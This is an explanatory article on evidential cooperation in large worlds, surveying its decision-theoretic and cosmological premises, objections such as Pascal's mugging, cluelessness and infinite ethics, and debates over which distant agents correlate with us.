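# Dawn Drescher and the objections to evidential cooperation in large worlds

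## The idea and who has written about it

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that, in a very large universe, we have a reason to act partly for the values of distant agents who reason like us, because our doing so is evidence that they do the same for our values. The parties exchange no messages, and most of them, if they exist, are so far away that even light sent from Earth would never reach them. Caspar Oesterheld set out the argument in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), under the earlier name multiverse-wide superrationality. The argument combines a view about how to make decisions with a view about how big the world is.

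### A dilemma against a near-copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Here is a version with money. You and another player sit in separate rooms. Each of you can keep $1, or give it up so that the other receives $10. You will never meet, nobody will find out what either of you did, and you care only about your own winnings, which are these:

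| | The other gives | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You give | $10 | $0 |
| You keep | $11 | $1 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose an act by what it causes. Your act causes nothing in the other room, so the probability *q* that you assign to the other player giving is the same whether you give or keep. Giving is worth 10*q* dollars and keeping is worth 1 + 10*q* dollars, so keeping is better by a dollar, even if the other player is an exact copy of you.

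Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, counting what it indicates as well as what it causes. If the other player thinks much as you do, your giving indicates that they give too. Let *p* be the probability that their choice matches yours. Giving is then worth 10*p* dollars on average. Keeping is worth your certain dollar plus ten more if your choices differ, or 1 + 10(1 − *p*) on average. Giving is therefore worth more when *p* exceeds 0.55, but a follower of CDT keeps the dollar at any *p*. Two identical followers of EDT leave with $10 each, compared with $1 each for two identical followers of CDT.

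The threshold is this low because the gift is much bigger than its cost. If a player can keep *k* or give *g*, the threshold is ½ + *k*/(2*g*). Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, use a game with a smaller gift relative to its cost. A player can keep $1 or give $2, so a match has to be more than 75% likely.

However, a single *p* doesn't show how much your expectations about the other player depend on your own choice. If *a* is the chance that they give when you give, and *b* is the chance that they give when you keep, then giving beats keeping whenever *a* − *b* is more than *k*/*g*, which is one tenth in the $10 game. If you are 95% sure that the other player gives no matter what you do, EDT recommends keeping the dollar.

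Chi and Aldred consider how far the reasoning extends beyond exact copies, which are a philosopher's device. They begin with a copy of you wearing different-coloured shoes, then move to copies who split off a day or a year ago and have lived elsewhere since, an identical twin, a random human, a random biological intelligence (including aliens), and finally any intelligence, including artificial ones. They use the term "acausal influence" for the evidential or logical connection between your choice and that of an agent you cannot physically affect. This connection weakens with each step in the list. It also applies to particular decisions, so you and a stranger might be very likely to make the same choice in this game but no more likely than chance to choose the same lunch.

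Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation without appealing to evidence. His idea, superrationality, is that reasoners facing the same problem will reach the same answer and should choose with that in mind. If both players must reach the same answer, the only possible outcomes are "both give" and "both keep", and giving is better because it yields $10 rather than $1. According to *Superrationality*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, he coined the word to avoid a dispute over who could claim the word "rational", and he never published a full theory. Oesterheld borrows the term but prefers to argue from the similarity of two agents' decision procedures, since there is usually no one to certify that both are rational. This argument is more cautious, and it makes the case for cooperating with any given agent depend on how similar that agent is to you.

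Many academic philosophers favor CDT and would keep the dollar throughout, so this argument gives them no reason to accept ECL.

### Why the size of the universe matters

A large enough world would contain near-copies of us, so this reasoning could matter in practice. Chi and Aldred give three ways in which the world might be large enough, any one of which would be enough. Space may be infinite, or at least far bigger than the part we can observe. Our universe may be one bubble among many, as the theory of eternal inflation implies. Or the Everett ("many-worlds") interpretation of quantum mechanics may be right, in which case the world keeps splitting into parallel branches. Everett branches would contain the agents most like us, but those agents probably want much the same things as we do, so there is less to gain from cooperating with them.

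In the cosmic version, a civilisation cooperates by spending some of its resources on what others value, and defects by spending everything on its own values. The payoff is what then exists in other places, rather than dollars. The argument therefore applies only to people who care about places they will never see. Someone who minds suffering wherever it occurs has something to gain from a distant civilisation's cooperation, unlike someone who wants only a comfortable life for herself.

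Chi and Aldred illustrate this with a toy model of a million agents. Ten thousand of them, including you, share your values, and the other 990,000 value things you are indifferent to. Each agent can either defect, producing $1 worth of what it values, or cooperate, producing $3 worth of value spread evenly over all million agents. Your choice raises the probability that another agent makes the same choice by 0.002 if that agent shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't.

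If you defect, your values gain about $21. One dollar is your own, and $20 comes from like-minded agents, who are more likely to keep their dollars if you keep yours. If you cooperate, your values gain about $30, of which $29.70 comes from agents with other values and three cents from your own $3. In a population this size, your choice matters almost entirely because of what it indicates about others.

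Cooperating still gives the higher total if both probabilities are halved (about $15 against $11), although many people's first reaction is that influence this faint cannot matter. The result is much more sensitive to the ratio between the two probabilities. If the figure for like-minded agents stays at 0.002, cooperating no longer gives the higher total once the figure for everybody else falls below about 0.0007. Nobody knows what the real ratio is. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) sketches a model of decision-making on which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. If he is right, the toy model's result could easily flip.

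### Oesterheld's argument and his advice

With these pieces in place, the 2017 argument is short.

1. The universe or multiverse contains a great many agents whom we can never affect.
2. Some of them decide in ways similar enough to ours that, if we take their values into account, they are more likely to take ours into account.
3. Those agents want different things from us. This is where the profit comes from. A distant agent who already shares your values is doing what you want anyway, whereas one with other values may be able to produce, cheaply, something that you prize and it does not.
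4. So everyone gains if each agent, wherever it is, works for a compromise among all the participants' values. To get the full gains, Oesterheld argues, all of them should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions (a utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it).

The case for ECL depends most on the claim about similar decisions, which Chi and Aldred defend by saying that reasoning tends to converge. If there is one correct way to reason, good reasoners will find it, and if there isn't, successful agents will still tend to settle on whatever works. Some of them should then see why it makes sense to cooperate with a copy, generalise from there and arrive at something like ECL. Chi and Aldred acknowledge that this argument is contested. It makes it plausible that some such agents exist, but it doesn't show how strongly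 those agents' choices correlate with ours.

Acting on the compromise also requires some idea of what the other participants want, and Oesterheld claims only that we can get "at least weak evidence" about this. He recommends promoting ordinary causal cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, which we can do without knowing what any particular alien wants. He also wants us to make sure that our descendants take part in superrational cooperation, because they will be smarter and better at working out how to benefit the other participants. Chi and Aldred conclude more specifically that, insofar as people build artificial general intelligence at all, it may be important to make it cooperative towards other value systems.

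### Who wrote what

Oesterheld's paper appeared in August 2017. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* (2017) lists it with a shorter summary, talks, and Lukas Gloor's introduction from the same year, *Commenting on MSR, Part 1: Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell* ("MSR" is the old name for ECL). Some of the early work on ECL took place at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and at its predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute. The current list in the *Overview* has nothing between 2018 and 2023. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) formally treats ECL as a bargaining problem. Lukas Finnveden also published a series of posts in 2023, which opens with *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The Center on Long-Term Risk no longer counts ECL among its research priorities.

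Chi Nguyen, who signs as Chi, and Will Aldred published the explainer on 24 February 2024. In it they announced a companion FAQ on common objections, which they published soon afterwards. Sylvester Kollin wrote the FAQ's part on decision theory. Dawn Drescher did not write the FAQ, and neither its text nor its acknowledgements mention her.

Drescher is a software engineer who founded EA Berlin, a local effective altruism (EA) group, and cofounded GiveWiki, a crowdsourced charity evaluator. She once worked for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, and she blogs at *Impartial Priorities*, where her 2026 posts are mostly about AI and wild animal welfare.

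Drescher has discussed ECL under her own name in *Dawn Drescher's Quick takes*, a page of short posts she began in 2020. In an entry of 24 August 2024, she describes her working ethics as a mess of principles that come out of compromise with everyone else's preferences, "probably" including ECL-style compromises. She gives ECL as one reason to help with projects whose goals she is neutral about, since agents like the people behind them may return the favour wherever her own goals are easy to achieve. She also thinks ECL has strong implications for where to donate, but that these are "still a bit underexplored". She treats ECL as one input among several and does not argue for it in the entry. An earlier post, *Self-study directions 2020*, summarises some of the 60-odd questions she had collected over three years, and its abstract does not mention ECL.

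Two further texts often come up in this connection, but their archived copies carry no byline, so attributing them needs care. *A think tank to investigate the game theory of ethics*, an entry in a 2022 competition for project ideas, proposes research to narrow down what the ECL compromise would be. In the replies, its unnamed author links to an article of theirs with examples of ECL at work in coordination within and between communities such as EA. The same replies credit Gary Drescher, who is a different person from Dawn Drescher, with work on superrationality. The Future Fund (2022), a philanthropic fund of the FTX Foundation, ran the competition with a deadline of 7 March and a prize of $5,000 for each idea it adopted, and received close to 1,000 submissions. The think tank is not among the winners or honourable mentions in Beckstead (2022), *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas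 Competition*. The other text is a later comment on a post about *acausal normalcy*, roughly the norms that agents without contact might work out and adhere to. The commenter had reached similar conclusions through ECL and compares the two approaches.

### ECL and acausal trade

The FAQ distinguishes ECL from acausal trade by its mechanism, though readers who know the latter term tend to assume the two are the same. Acausal trade is exchange between agents without contact, usually based on each predicting or simulating the other. Each trader offers to do something for the other on the condition that the other does something in return. Someone acting on ECL makes no offer. She does her part, and her doing so gives her evidence that agents like her are more likely to do theirs.

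A commenter on LessWrong doubted that ECL differs in kind from acausal trade. Oesterheld allows in his paper that superrationality may be a special case of acausal trade, in which the agents know of the correlation directly and can skip the work of modelling each other. The commenter thought they would have to do that work after all. If you resemble some agent X in every way except that you have adopted ECL and X hasn't, adopting it may have destroyed the correlation you were relying on. So you need a correlation between your current deliberation and X's that survives your reasoning about it. The commenter suspected that finding a stable answer to that problem would look a lot like what acausal traders do.

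Someone replying in the thread said they were confused about exactly how ECL relates to trade, but offered some practical contrasts. A trader wants to check that the partner is delivering, while in ECL there is nothing to check. Learning a lot about a partner helps a trader but may hurt in ECL, presumably because your choice is no longer evidence about what the partner did once you already know it. ECL also doesn't strictly need a partner who thinks. If you somehow believed that a rock was more likely to fall given that you raise your hand, you could "do ECL" with the rock, though you could hardly trade with it.

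The rock example shows that, in principle, one idea can apply without the other. This is clearest when something outside the agents' reasoning guarantees the correlation, as with several copies of one program running on nearly the same input. Humans wondering about aliens have no such guarantee. They have to infer the correlation by thinking about how the aliens think, including what the aliens think of agents like us, and in that case the commenter's doubt seems right.

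## Checking the premises: decision theory, small odds and infinite worlds

Anyone who acts on ECL has to accept that a choice can matter because of what it indicates, and that the universe is big enough for this to add up. In the 2022 proposal *A think tank to investigate the game theory of ethics*, an unnamed Forum user sees "a few weaknesses" in the argument for ECL but doesn't list them. The user suggests that experts in game theory and physics first work out together exactly what the argument assumes and how likely those assumptions are. Chi and Aldred's FAQ, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), briefly answers each of the usual objections, though some answers are more convincing than others.

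### Losing money with causal decision theory

A follower of CDT keeps the dollar even when playing against a near-copy, so the case for ECL needs some reason to doubt CDT. The best-known reason is Newcomb's problem. You can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If she is right 99% of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. CDT still recommends taking both, because the contents of the opaque box are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. Defenders say that CDT chooses the best option in whatever situation the predictor has created, and that she gave the one-boxers a better situation.

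Intuitions about this case remain divided, so Sylvester Kollin, in his part of the FAQ, adds problems in which he thinks CDT clearly goes wrong. One is "Betting on the past", from the philosopher Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), which Dawn Drescher summarised at length in a 2020 post listed on EA Forum's *Decision theory* page. Bob has a slip of paper with a proposition P written on it, and you must take one of two bets on P. P is the proposition that the past state of the world causes you to choose Bet 2 now.

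| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

You can't change the past, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false. So according to Ahmed, CDT recommends Bet 1. But if you take Bet 1, the past did not cause you to take Bet 2, so P is false and you lose $1. If you take Bet 2, P is true (setting aside choices that happen by pure chance) and you win $1, so you never win or lose $10.

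A commenter under the FAQ thinks even CDT gives no reason to take Bet 1. They read the slip as "you will take Bet 2", which you make true by taking Bet 2. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends a form of CDT, makes a similar point in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*. He adds that if Bob settles the bets by watching which one you take, the payoff depends on your act, which is entirely under your control. In a stricter version from Ahmed, P is about the state of the world long ago and what it entails under a particular system of laws. CDT may well recommend the equivalent of Bet 1 there, but Schwarz's own intuition weakly favors that bet too, so the case looks to him like another version of Newcomb's problem.

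Schwarz finds a related case, a bet about the laws of nature, much harder. You have strong evidence for a deterministic system of laws, and you raise your hand to affirm it or lower your hand to deny it. You want to affirm truths and deny falsehoods. CDT holds the distant past fixed. Suppose the past and the laws together entail that you lower your hand. If you raised it, the laws would be false and you would be affirming a falsehood, while lowering it leaves at least a small chance that your denial is correct. Now suppose they don't entail that you lower it. If you did, the laws would be false and your denial would certainly be correct, whereas an affirmation would only probably be correct. Lowering your hand is better in both cases, so CDT seems to recommend denying the system despite your strong evidence for it. Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that this is the wrong answer. Adam Elga, in *Confession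 of a causal decision theorist*, argues that no theory in a broad family that includes CDT can recommend both the right choice in this bet and taking both boxes in a suitable Newcomb problem.

The commenter also objects more generally that these problems are underspecified and that thought experiments almost never generate evidence. In another of Kollin's cases, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. CDT arguably recommends pressing. The commenter replies that an altruistic Paul might reasonably press and accept the risk, while a totally selfish Paul already counts as a psychopath and has an ordinary causal reason not to press. This is a fair criticism of the button case, and Kollin calls CDT's verdict there "much more contested".

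The commenter's further charge, that the alternative to CDT "basically defies known physics", is much weaker. Joe Carlsmith's main example in *Can you control the past?* (2021) is a pair of identical deterministic programs given identical inputs. When one moves its arm, so does the other, light-years away and with no delay. This happens because both run the same computation, without any signal passing between them. The only open question is whether such a program should take this into account when it chooses.

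### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) give a numerical example in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box you buy therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, which makes it worth 75 cents on average. Since you would lose 25 cents on average, EDT recommends buying neither.

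CDT recommends buying. The contents are already fixed, so a follower of CDT relies on what she believed about them before taking her own choice into account. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted she would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. She values that box at $1.50 or more, so she buys it. Once she has paid, she can infer from her purchase what the seller probably predicted, and she too expects the box to be empty.

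Now suppose that the sale is on Tuesday, that the seller made her prediction on Sunday, and that on Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer treats her own choice on Tuesday as she would any other future event. She expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so she pays the $0.20. She could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

The seller doesn't need to predict very well. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. At least one box will still look worth $1.05 or more to the buyer, but the box the buyer chooses will be worth about 94 cents on average. People are probably predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to an online rock-paper-scissors bot that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

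You could make your choice unpredictable by tossing a coin, but the seller might leave both boxes empty if she sees the coin. Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* offers a more principled reply. On the version of CDT he prefers, an option has to look best at the moment you choose it, and here none does. If you settle on box 1, box 2 looks more likely to contain money, and if you settle on buying nothing, both boxes look full. On this view, you should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how your indecision ends, you make a profit on average and have no reason to pay on Monday. If she can, Schwarz thinks that either declining is best or the norms of rationality don't settle what you should do. Oesterheld and Conitzer want a theory that also works well for thoroughly predictable agents, such as a computer program whose code the seller has read.

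They call their case "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", but repaired versions of CDT matter more for ECL than the orthodox one. Schwarz's version still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and so does another repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider, in which the buyer considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the worst of them. Either theory would keep the dollar against a near-copy, because keeping is better whatever the other player does. The Adversarial Offer is therefore strong evidence against textbook CDT but much weaker evidence for the kind of theory ECL needs.

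CDT is also "the dominant theory among working decision theorists", according to the terminology notes in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy. A significant minority of academic philosophers support EDT, while others regard its advice to take one box as a decisive reason to reject it. Chi and Aldred conclude only that high confidence in CDT isn't justified, and the arguments support that modest claim.

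### The smoking lesion

EDT also faces an apparent counterexample. Susan believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that the two are correlated only because a certain condition tends to cause both. She would enjoy smoking whether or not she has cancer. Most people think she should smoke, as CDT recommends. But smoking seems to be evidence of cancer, so EDT seems to recommend that she give up a harmless pleasure just to avoid that evidence.

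The usual answer is the tickle defence. The condition presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, and Susan can notice this craving (the "tickle") before she decides. Suppose that 60% of people with the craving have the condition, whether or not they go on to smoke. Once Susan notices her craving, her credence that she has the condition should be 60%. Smoking wouldn't change that, so EDT permits her to smoke. Ahmed's wider point, which Kollin quotes in the FAQ, is that EDT uses the agent's own conditional credences, not frequencies in the population.

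The defence works if the condition acts through Susan's desires and she knows what they are. If the condition also shaped how she reasons, her final decision could still be evidence of whether she has it, and EDT might again recommend abstaining.

This has an awkward consequence for ECL that Kollin doesn't discuss. If you already know before choosing that you are the cooperative sort, you already know much of what you could have learned about distant agents with the same temperament by cooperating. Any remaining evidence has to come from the deliberation itself, from working through the problem and reaching one conclusion instead of another. So a defender of EDT who relies on the tickle defence for Susan can't count every resemblance between us and the aliens in favour of ECL. How much correlation remains is part of the dispute over who is correlated with whom, in which DiGiovanni is the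 main sceptic.

You don't strictly need EDT to accept ECL. Functional decision theory, which is based on logical connections between your choice and the other agent's, is also supposed to recommend cooperating with near-copies. But it has no clear formalisation, so nobody can say with confidence what it recommends when the other agents are merely similar to you. Kollin has argued elsewhere that it may not support such broad cooperation.

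### Small credences and small chances

William MacAskill and colleagues argue that if you are unsure which theory is right, you should usually act on EDT. In their argument, the evidentialist's wager, you weigh each theory's verdict by your credence in the theory and by how much is at stake according to it. Much more is at stake according to EDT, because your choice is evidence about the choices of very many others. A small credence in EDT can therefore outweigh a large credence in CDT.

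In the toy model of a million agents, cooperating is worth about $9 more to your values than defecting under EDT. Under CDT it loses you 97 cents, because you give up a dollar and get back three cents' worth. If a dollar counts the same under both theories, cooperating has the higher expected value once your credence in EDT passes about one in ten. With a hundred times as many agents, in the same proportions and with the same probabilities, the threshold drops to about one in a thousand, and in a big enough universe almost any credence in EDT is enough.

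This is where people start to suspect a Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises you an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. However little you believe him, he can name a reward so large that the expected value favours handing it over. Chi and Aldred accept the objection when it comes from someone who is nearly certain of CDT and would act on ECL only because of the stakes. They say they share the discomfort with betting on worldviews one finds absurd. But they answer that nobody should be that certain of CDT, so the force of the objection depends entirely on the arguments about boxes and bets. Someone with a 20% credence in EDT is not being mugged, while someone who has read those arguments and still gives EDT a one in a million chance has a legitimate complaint.

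A separate worry is that your influence on any particular alien is tiny. If you shift every agent's behaviour by a small but definite amount, the shifts add up. If you instead have a small chance of making a difference to each agent, whether you can be confident of affecting any of them depends on how those chances are related. Oesterheld compares the situation to a box of a million balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. You should expect about 1,000 blue balls, give or take 32 (one standard deviation), and the chance of there being none is negligible.

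The answer fails if the chances are fully correlated. You then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of influencing all million agents, and otherwise you influence none. The average is still 1,000, but the chance of having any influence really is small. Chi and Aldred think few people would hold this view unless they were already very confident in CDT.

They may be too quick here, because many cases fall between the two extremes. Suppose you give even odds to two hypotheses: either each agent has an independent 1 in 500 chance of being linked to you, or the whole idea of correlation with aliens is a mistake and every chance is zero. You again expect 1,000 hits on average, but half the time you get none, and adding more agents doesn't change that. Nobody thinks it absurd to act on even odds, so this isn't a mugging, but the size of the universe can't remove doubts that apply to every agent at once. Another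 commenter under the FAQ makes the related point that correlated agents' efforts could succeed or fail together, because the agents will tend to share biases and because problems such as AI alignment may be equally hard everywhere.

### Cluelessness

Cluelessness is being so uncertain about an act's total effects that you can't say whether they are good or bad on balance. Chi and Aldred discuss two versions of the objection. In the first, a large world contains strange things we know nothing about, and our choices might acausally influence some of them in enormously good or enormously bad ways, which could turn ECL's value from positive to negative. They answer that ignoring ECL doesn't avoid the problem. If acausal influence is real, someone improving the lives of farm animals also has these unpredictable effects, whether or not she thinks about them.

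The second version turns the point into a wager. If the world is large and I have acausal effects, I am clueless about what to do. I can see which acts are better only if the world is small or I have no such effects, so I might as well act as if the world were small. Chi and Aldred are uncomfortable with this because always assuming that one isn't clueless would commit them to many other wagers they don't like.

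The commenter who wrote about shared biases also gives a numerical example that poses a problem for both sides. Suppose you have a 10% credence in acausal influence, and if it exists, the expected value of some act is somewhere between −5×10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹, a range you can't narrow down. You have a 90% credence that there is no such influence, in which case the act is worth 10²⁰. Its overall expected value is then between about −5×10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰. The 10²⁰ is too small to make a noticeable difference to this range, and you can't tell whether the act is good or bad. For the whole range to be above zero, your credence in acausal influence would have to be below about 2 in 10³¹.

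The example relies on the same comparison of stakes across theories as the evidentialist's wager. If the stakes under EDT are so large that even a small credence in it can decide what you do, then the deep uncertainty under EDT also affects everything you do. It seems hard to accept the first inference and reject the second. You could refuse to compare stakes across theories, but then the wager would no longer give you a reason to act on ECL.

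Chi and Aldred are right that cluelessness is no special problem for ECL. But this is little help in deciding what to do, because showing that farm animal welfare has the same problem doesn't solve it for ECL. A defender has to argue that the acausal effects we can't foresee don't outweigh the ones we can, such as other agents' cooperation. Cluelessness in general is still actively debated, and Aldred posted the results of a "Cluelessness Critiques Competition" on the EA Forum in August 2026.

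### Infinite worlds

An infinite universe would contain more than enough correlated agents, but it makes their total gains hard to compare. If infinitely many copies of you each gain $1, your values gain infinitely many dollars. If each copy gains $2 instead, the total is the same infinity in standard cardinal arithmetic, because you could number the dollars 1, 2, 3 and so on in both cases and pair them off with none left over. Defecting for $1 and cooperating for $10 are then equally good, so ECL gives you no reason to cooperate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the related worry that an infinite universe may already contain infinite happiness and infinite suffering, in which case nobody can change either total.

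Chi and Aldred reply that infinity is everyone's problem, and they mention three families of repair that rank $2 above $1:

- Expansionist approaches compare the totals inside a region and let the region grow. When it contains *n* copies, the totals are $*n* and $2*n*, so the second is ahead at every size.
- Discounting approaches give agents smaller and smaller weights so that the total is finite. One of these, UDASSA, weights each agent by the length of the computer program needed to point to it. The weights then depend on the programming language. Holden Karnofsky, who considers it the best contender, cheerfully admits that this is arbitrary.
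- Bostrom's "hyperreal" approach uses a number system that has infinite numbers of different sizes, in which twice an infinite number is bigger than the number itself.

None of these is fully satisfactory, as Chi and Aldred admit. They quote Carlsmith's complaint that such proposals tend to give no guidance on many choices, or to conflict with very plausible principles, such as helping infinitely many people when it harms no one. Still, anyone who thinks that charity makes sense in an infinite universe needs some proposal of this kind, and any of these three would also let ECL distinguish cooperating from defecting. In any case, ECL requires only a very large universe, not an infinite one.

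One possible repair does create special trouble for ECL, though, as Chi and Aldred concede in a footnote. The "causal approach", which Bostrom also discusses, evaluates an act by what it causes, so the cooperation of distant agents doesn't count in your decision because you didn't cause it.

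## Finding the partners and the compromise

Even if the premises of ECL hold, someone who wants to act on it still has to work out whose choices are correlated with hers and what those agents want. The boldest answer comes from *A think tank to investigate the game theory of ethics*. Its unnamed author (hereafter "the proposer") thinks ECL implies "one optimal system of ethics", which is the compromise between the preferences of all agents who cooperate with each other acausally. The proposer thinks finding this compromise would solve ethics "for all practical purposes".

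The proposer doesn't claim to know what the compromise contains. The think tank would treat the ethical systems and bargaining methods on Earth as a sample. It would extrapolate to unobserved kinds of agents using convergent drives, which are aims that almost any agent has reason to pursue whatever else it wants, such as acquiring resources. The proposer doubts that we would ever be certain of the answer, but hopes to get from "overwhelming Knightian uncertainty", where we can't assign probabilities, to uncertainty that we can quantify. This work might rule out many ethical systems.

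### The exchange beneath the proposal

An unnamed critic replied that there may be no single compromise to find. Under ECL, each person should compromise with the agents whose choices correlate with their own. If your agents are different from mine and have different values, I could solve ethics for myself but not for you. One solution would fit everybody only if all agents in the multiverse correlated with each other to exactly the same degree, which the critic thought "exceedingly unlikely".

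The critic had called correlated agents "copies", and the proposer took this to mean agents with the same values, who indeed have nothing to trade with each other. But the proposer thinks the partners have superrationality itself in common. You have learned of the idea, others have probably learned of it too, and this lets you coordinate without communicating. It helps to look for Schelling points, which are solutions that stand out to everybody. For example, two people who forgot to arrange where to meet in a railway station might both go to the clock.

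After clearing up the word "copies", the critic asked whether everyone who thinks superrationally really correlates, since even your past self doesn't fully correlate with you. The critic also complained that Oesterheld often treats "agents similar enough to me" and "all superrationalists" as the same group, though he prefers to argue from similar decision algorithms. The critic asked whether the proposer would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with anyone who accepted superrationality.

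The proposer said yes, and argued that the correlation follows from what superrationalists do. Each of them infers what the others want, calculates the compromise, and acts on it with whatever resources they have. Their actions may be very different, but their goals will match to the extent that they made the same inferences and chose the same bargaining solution.

You can accept all of this and still share the critic's worry. These points explain why agents who have already joined would pursue similar goals, but ECL gives you a reason to join only if your joining makes it more likely that others join. Two agents can calculate the same compromise even if neither one's joining makes the other's more likely.

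The critic then offered themselves as a counterexample. They were "completely on board" with superrationality but would still defect against the proposer, because they didn't believe that the two of them correlated. The proposer answered with a narrower term, "superrational cooperator", for someone who knows about superrationality and also wants the gains from it. This excludes followers of CDT and people whose values are local or easily satisfied, but not the critic, who may want the gains as much as anyone and only doubts that cooperating with the proposer would bring any. Reserving the term for people who actually cooperate would make it true by definition that they cooperate, but you would still have to find out who they are.

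The proposer's last argument is better. To profit from defecting, you need others to expect you to cooperate, but your defection is evidence that you belong to a group they won't trust. The more reliably a group cooperates, the more its members can gain by defecting, so the proposer guesses that cooperation rates above 99% or so quickly become less likely. The winning strategy is to be a simple and obvious cooperator, since trying to be clever probably loses more than it gains. This seems right as a reply to someone who believes in the correlation and hopes to exploit it, but the critic denied the correlation. The argument also depends on what others predict about you, which belongs more to acausal trade than to ECL.

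So the objection about separate sets of partners stands, but the counterexample proves less than the critic suggested. One defector is compatible with a weak correlation across a great many agents, and the toy model of a million agents requires only a weak correlation.

### Clusters, knowledge and a circle of three

Chi and Aldred's FAQ, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, identifies the partners more cautiously, as "some subset" of the naturally evolved civilisations and artificial superintelligences throughout the multiverse. In the simplest model, everyone who does ECL cooperates with everyone else who does it. But decision processes may form clusters, with acausal influence within each cluster and none between them. The critic would then be right, and each cluster would have its own compromise.

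Knowledge may also prevent cooperation, because a distant superintelligence that already knows everything we do gets no evidence about our actions from its own choice. Updatelessness might help. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have wanted before it learned about us, so it can still treat our actions as uncertain. Otherwise, as Chi and Aldred point out, anyone working on ECL has to ask when to stop learning about other civilisations.

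This means acausal influence can run in only one direction. Our choice might give us evidence about what the superintelligence does, even though its choice gives it no evidence about us. Chi and Aldred imagine a circle in which Alice influences Bob, Bob influences Charlie, and Charlie influences Alice. They currently think Alice should benefit Charlie's values rather than Bob's, which may seem backwards, since Bob is the one she influences.

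Suppose that helping someone costs $1 and gives them $10, and that when an agent adopts a rule, the agent they influence becomes 50 percentage points more likely to adopt it too. Under the rule "help the agent you influence", Alice helps Bob, and her choice is evidence that Bob helps Charlie, which does nothing for her. Under the rule "help the agent who influences you", Alice helps Charlie, and her choice is evidence that Bob helps Alice. She pays $1 and gains $5 on average. Alice therefore needs to know who influences her, not only whom she influences.

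Chi and Aldred would leave such details to the future. They also hope the details matter less than they seem to, because even a narrow set of partners might have values roughly representative of a larger group that is easier to study, such as all evolved civilisations and their digital descendants.

### If correlation follows values

Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (June 2023), argues that we should expect the opposite, though he warns that the piece asserts his views more strongly than he held them. He fully accepts ECL in theory but objects that humans can't find out what their correlated agents want.

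According to Buhler, two agents need more than compatible decision theories to correlate. They must also process information in similar ways and have received similar evidence, so that they reach the same belief about whether they correlate. Just as two animals that look and behave the same usually share an ancestor, two agents that meet all these conditions most likely have a common origin in genes, experiences or architecture, and that origin also shapes what they value.

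He asks us to imagine that Alice, after lunch, plays one prisoner's dilemma against her pre-lunch self and another against a random superrationalist from somewhere in the multiverse. Nearly everyone would bet that she correlates more with her earlier self. The agents she correlates with are therefore a poor sample of superrationalists. Excluding those who share her values wouldn't make the sample representative, because the others also had to come to reason like her by one of only a few routes.

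Buhler says that DiGiovanni makes the same case better. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans and early AIs, and probably of advanced superintelligences too. In his model, agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values, which supports the same conclusion as Buhler's argument. His article is dated 2025, but Buhler dates the argument to 2023. In a later note, DiGiovanni writes that it "basically holds up", though he considers it less important than other topics people could think about.

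How much would correlation have to follow values before ECL stopped recommending a compromise? In the toy model, cooperating turns $1 into $3 of value spread over everyone. Call that multiplier *g*. Let *s* be the share of agents who have your values, *r* the amount by which your choice raises the probability that any one of them chooses the same, and *q* the corresponding figure for everyone else. In a large population, cooperating is better for your values when

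*g*[(1 − *s*)*q* + *sr*] > *r*.

With *g* = 3 and *s* = 1%, *q* must be at least about a third of *r*. If DiGiovanni's "much more" means ten times more, cooperating loses.

The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. Buhler acknowledges in a footnote that the gains might be fairly large even if very few of your correlated agents have different values, provided that the total number of agents is enormous or infinite. In this model, a large total doesn't make the compromise worthwhile, because a bigger world also contains more agents who share your values, and your cooperation is evidence that they too are spending their resources on other people's values.

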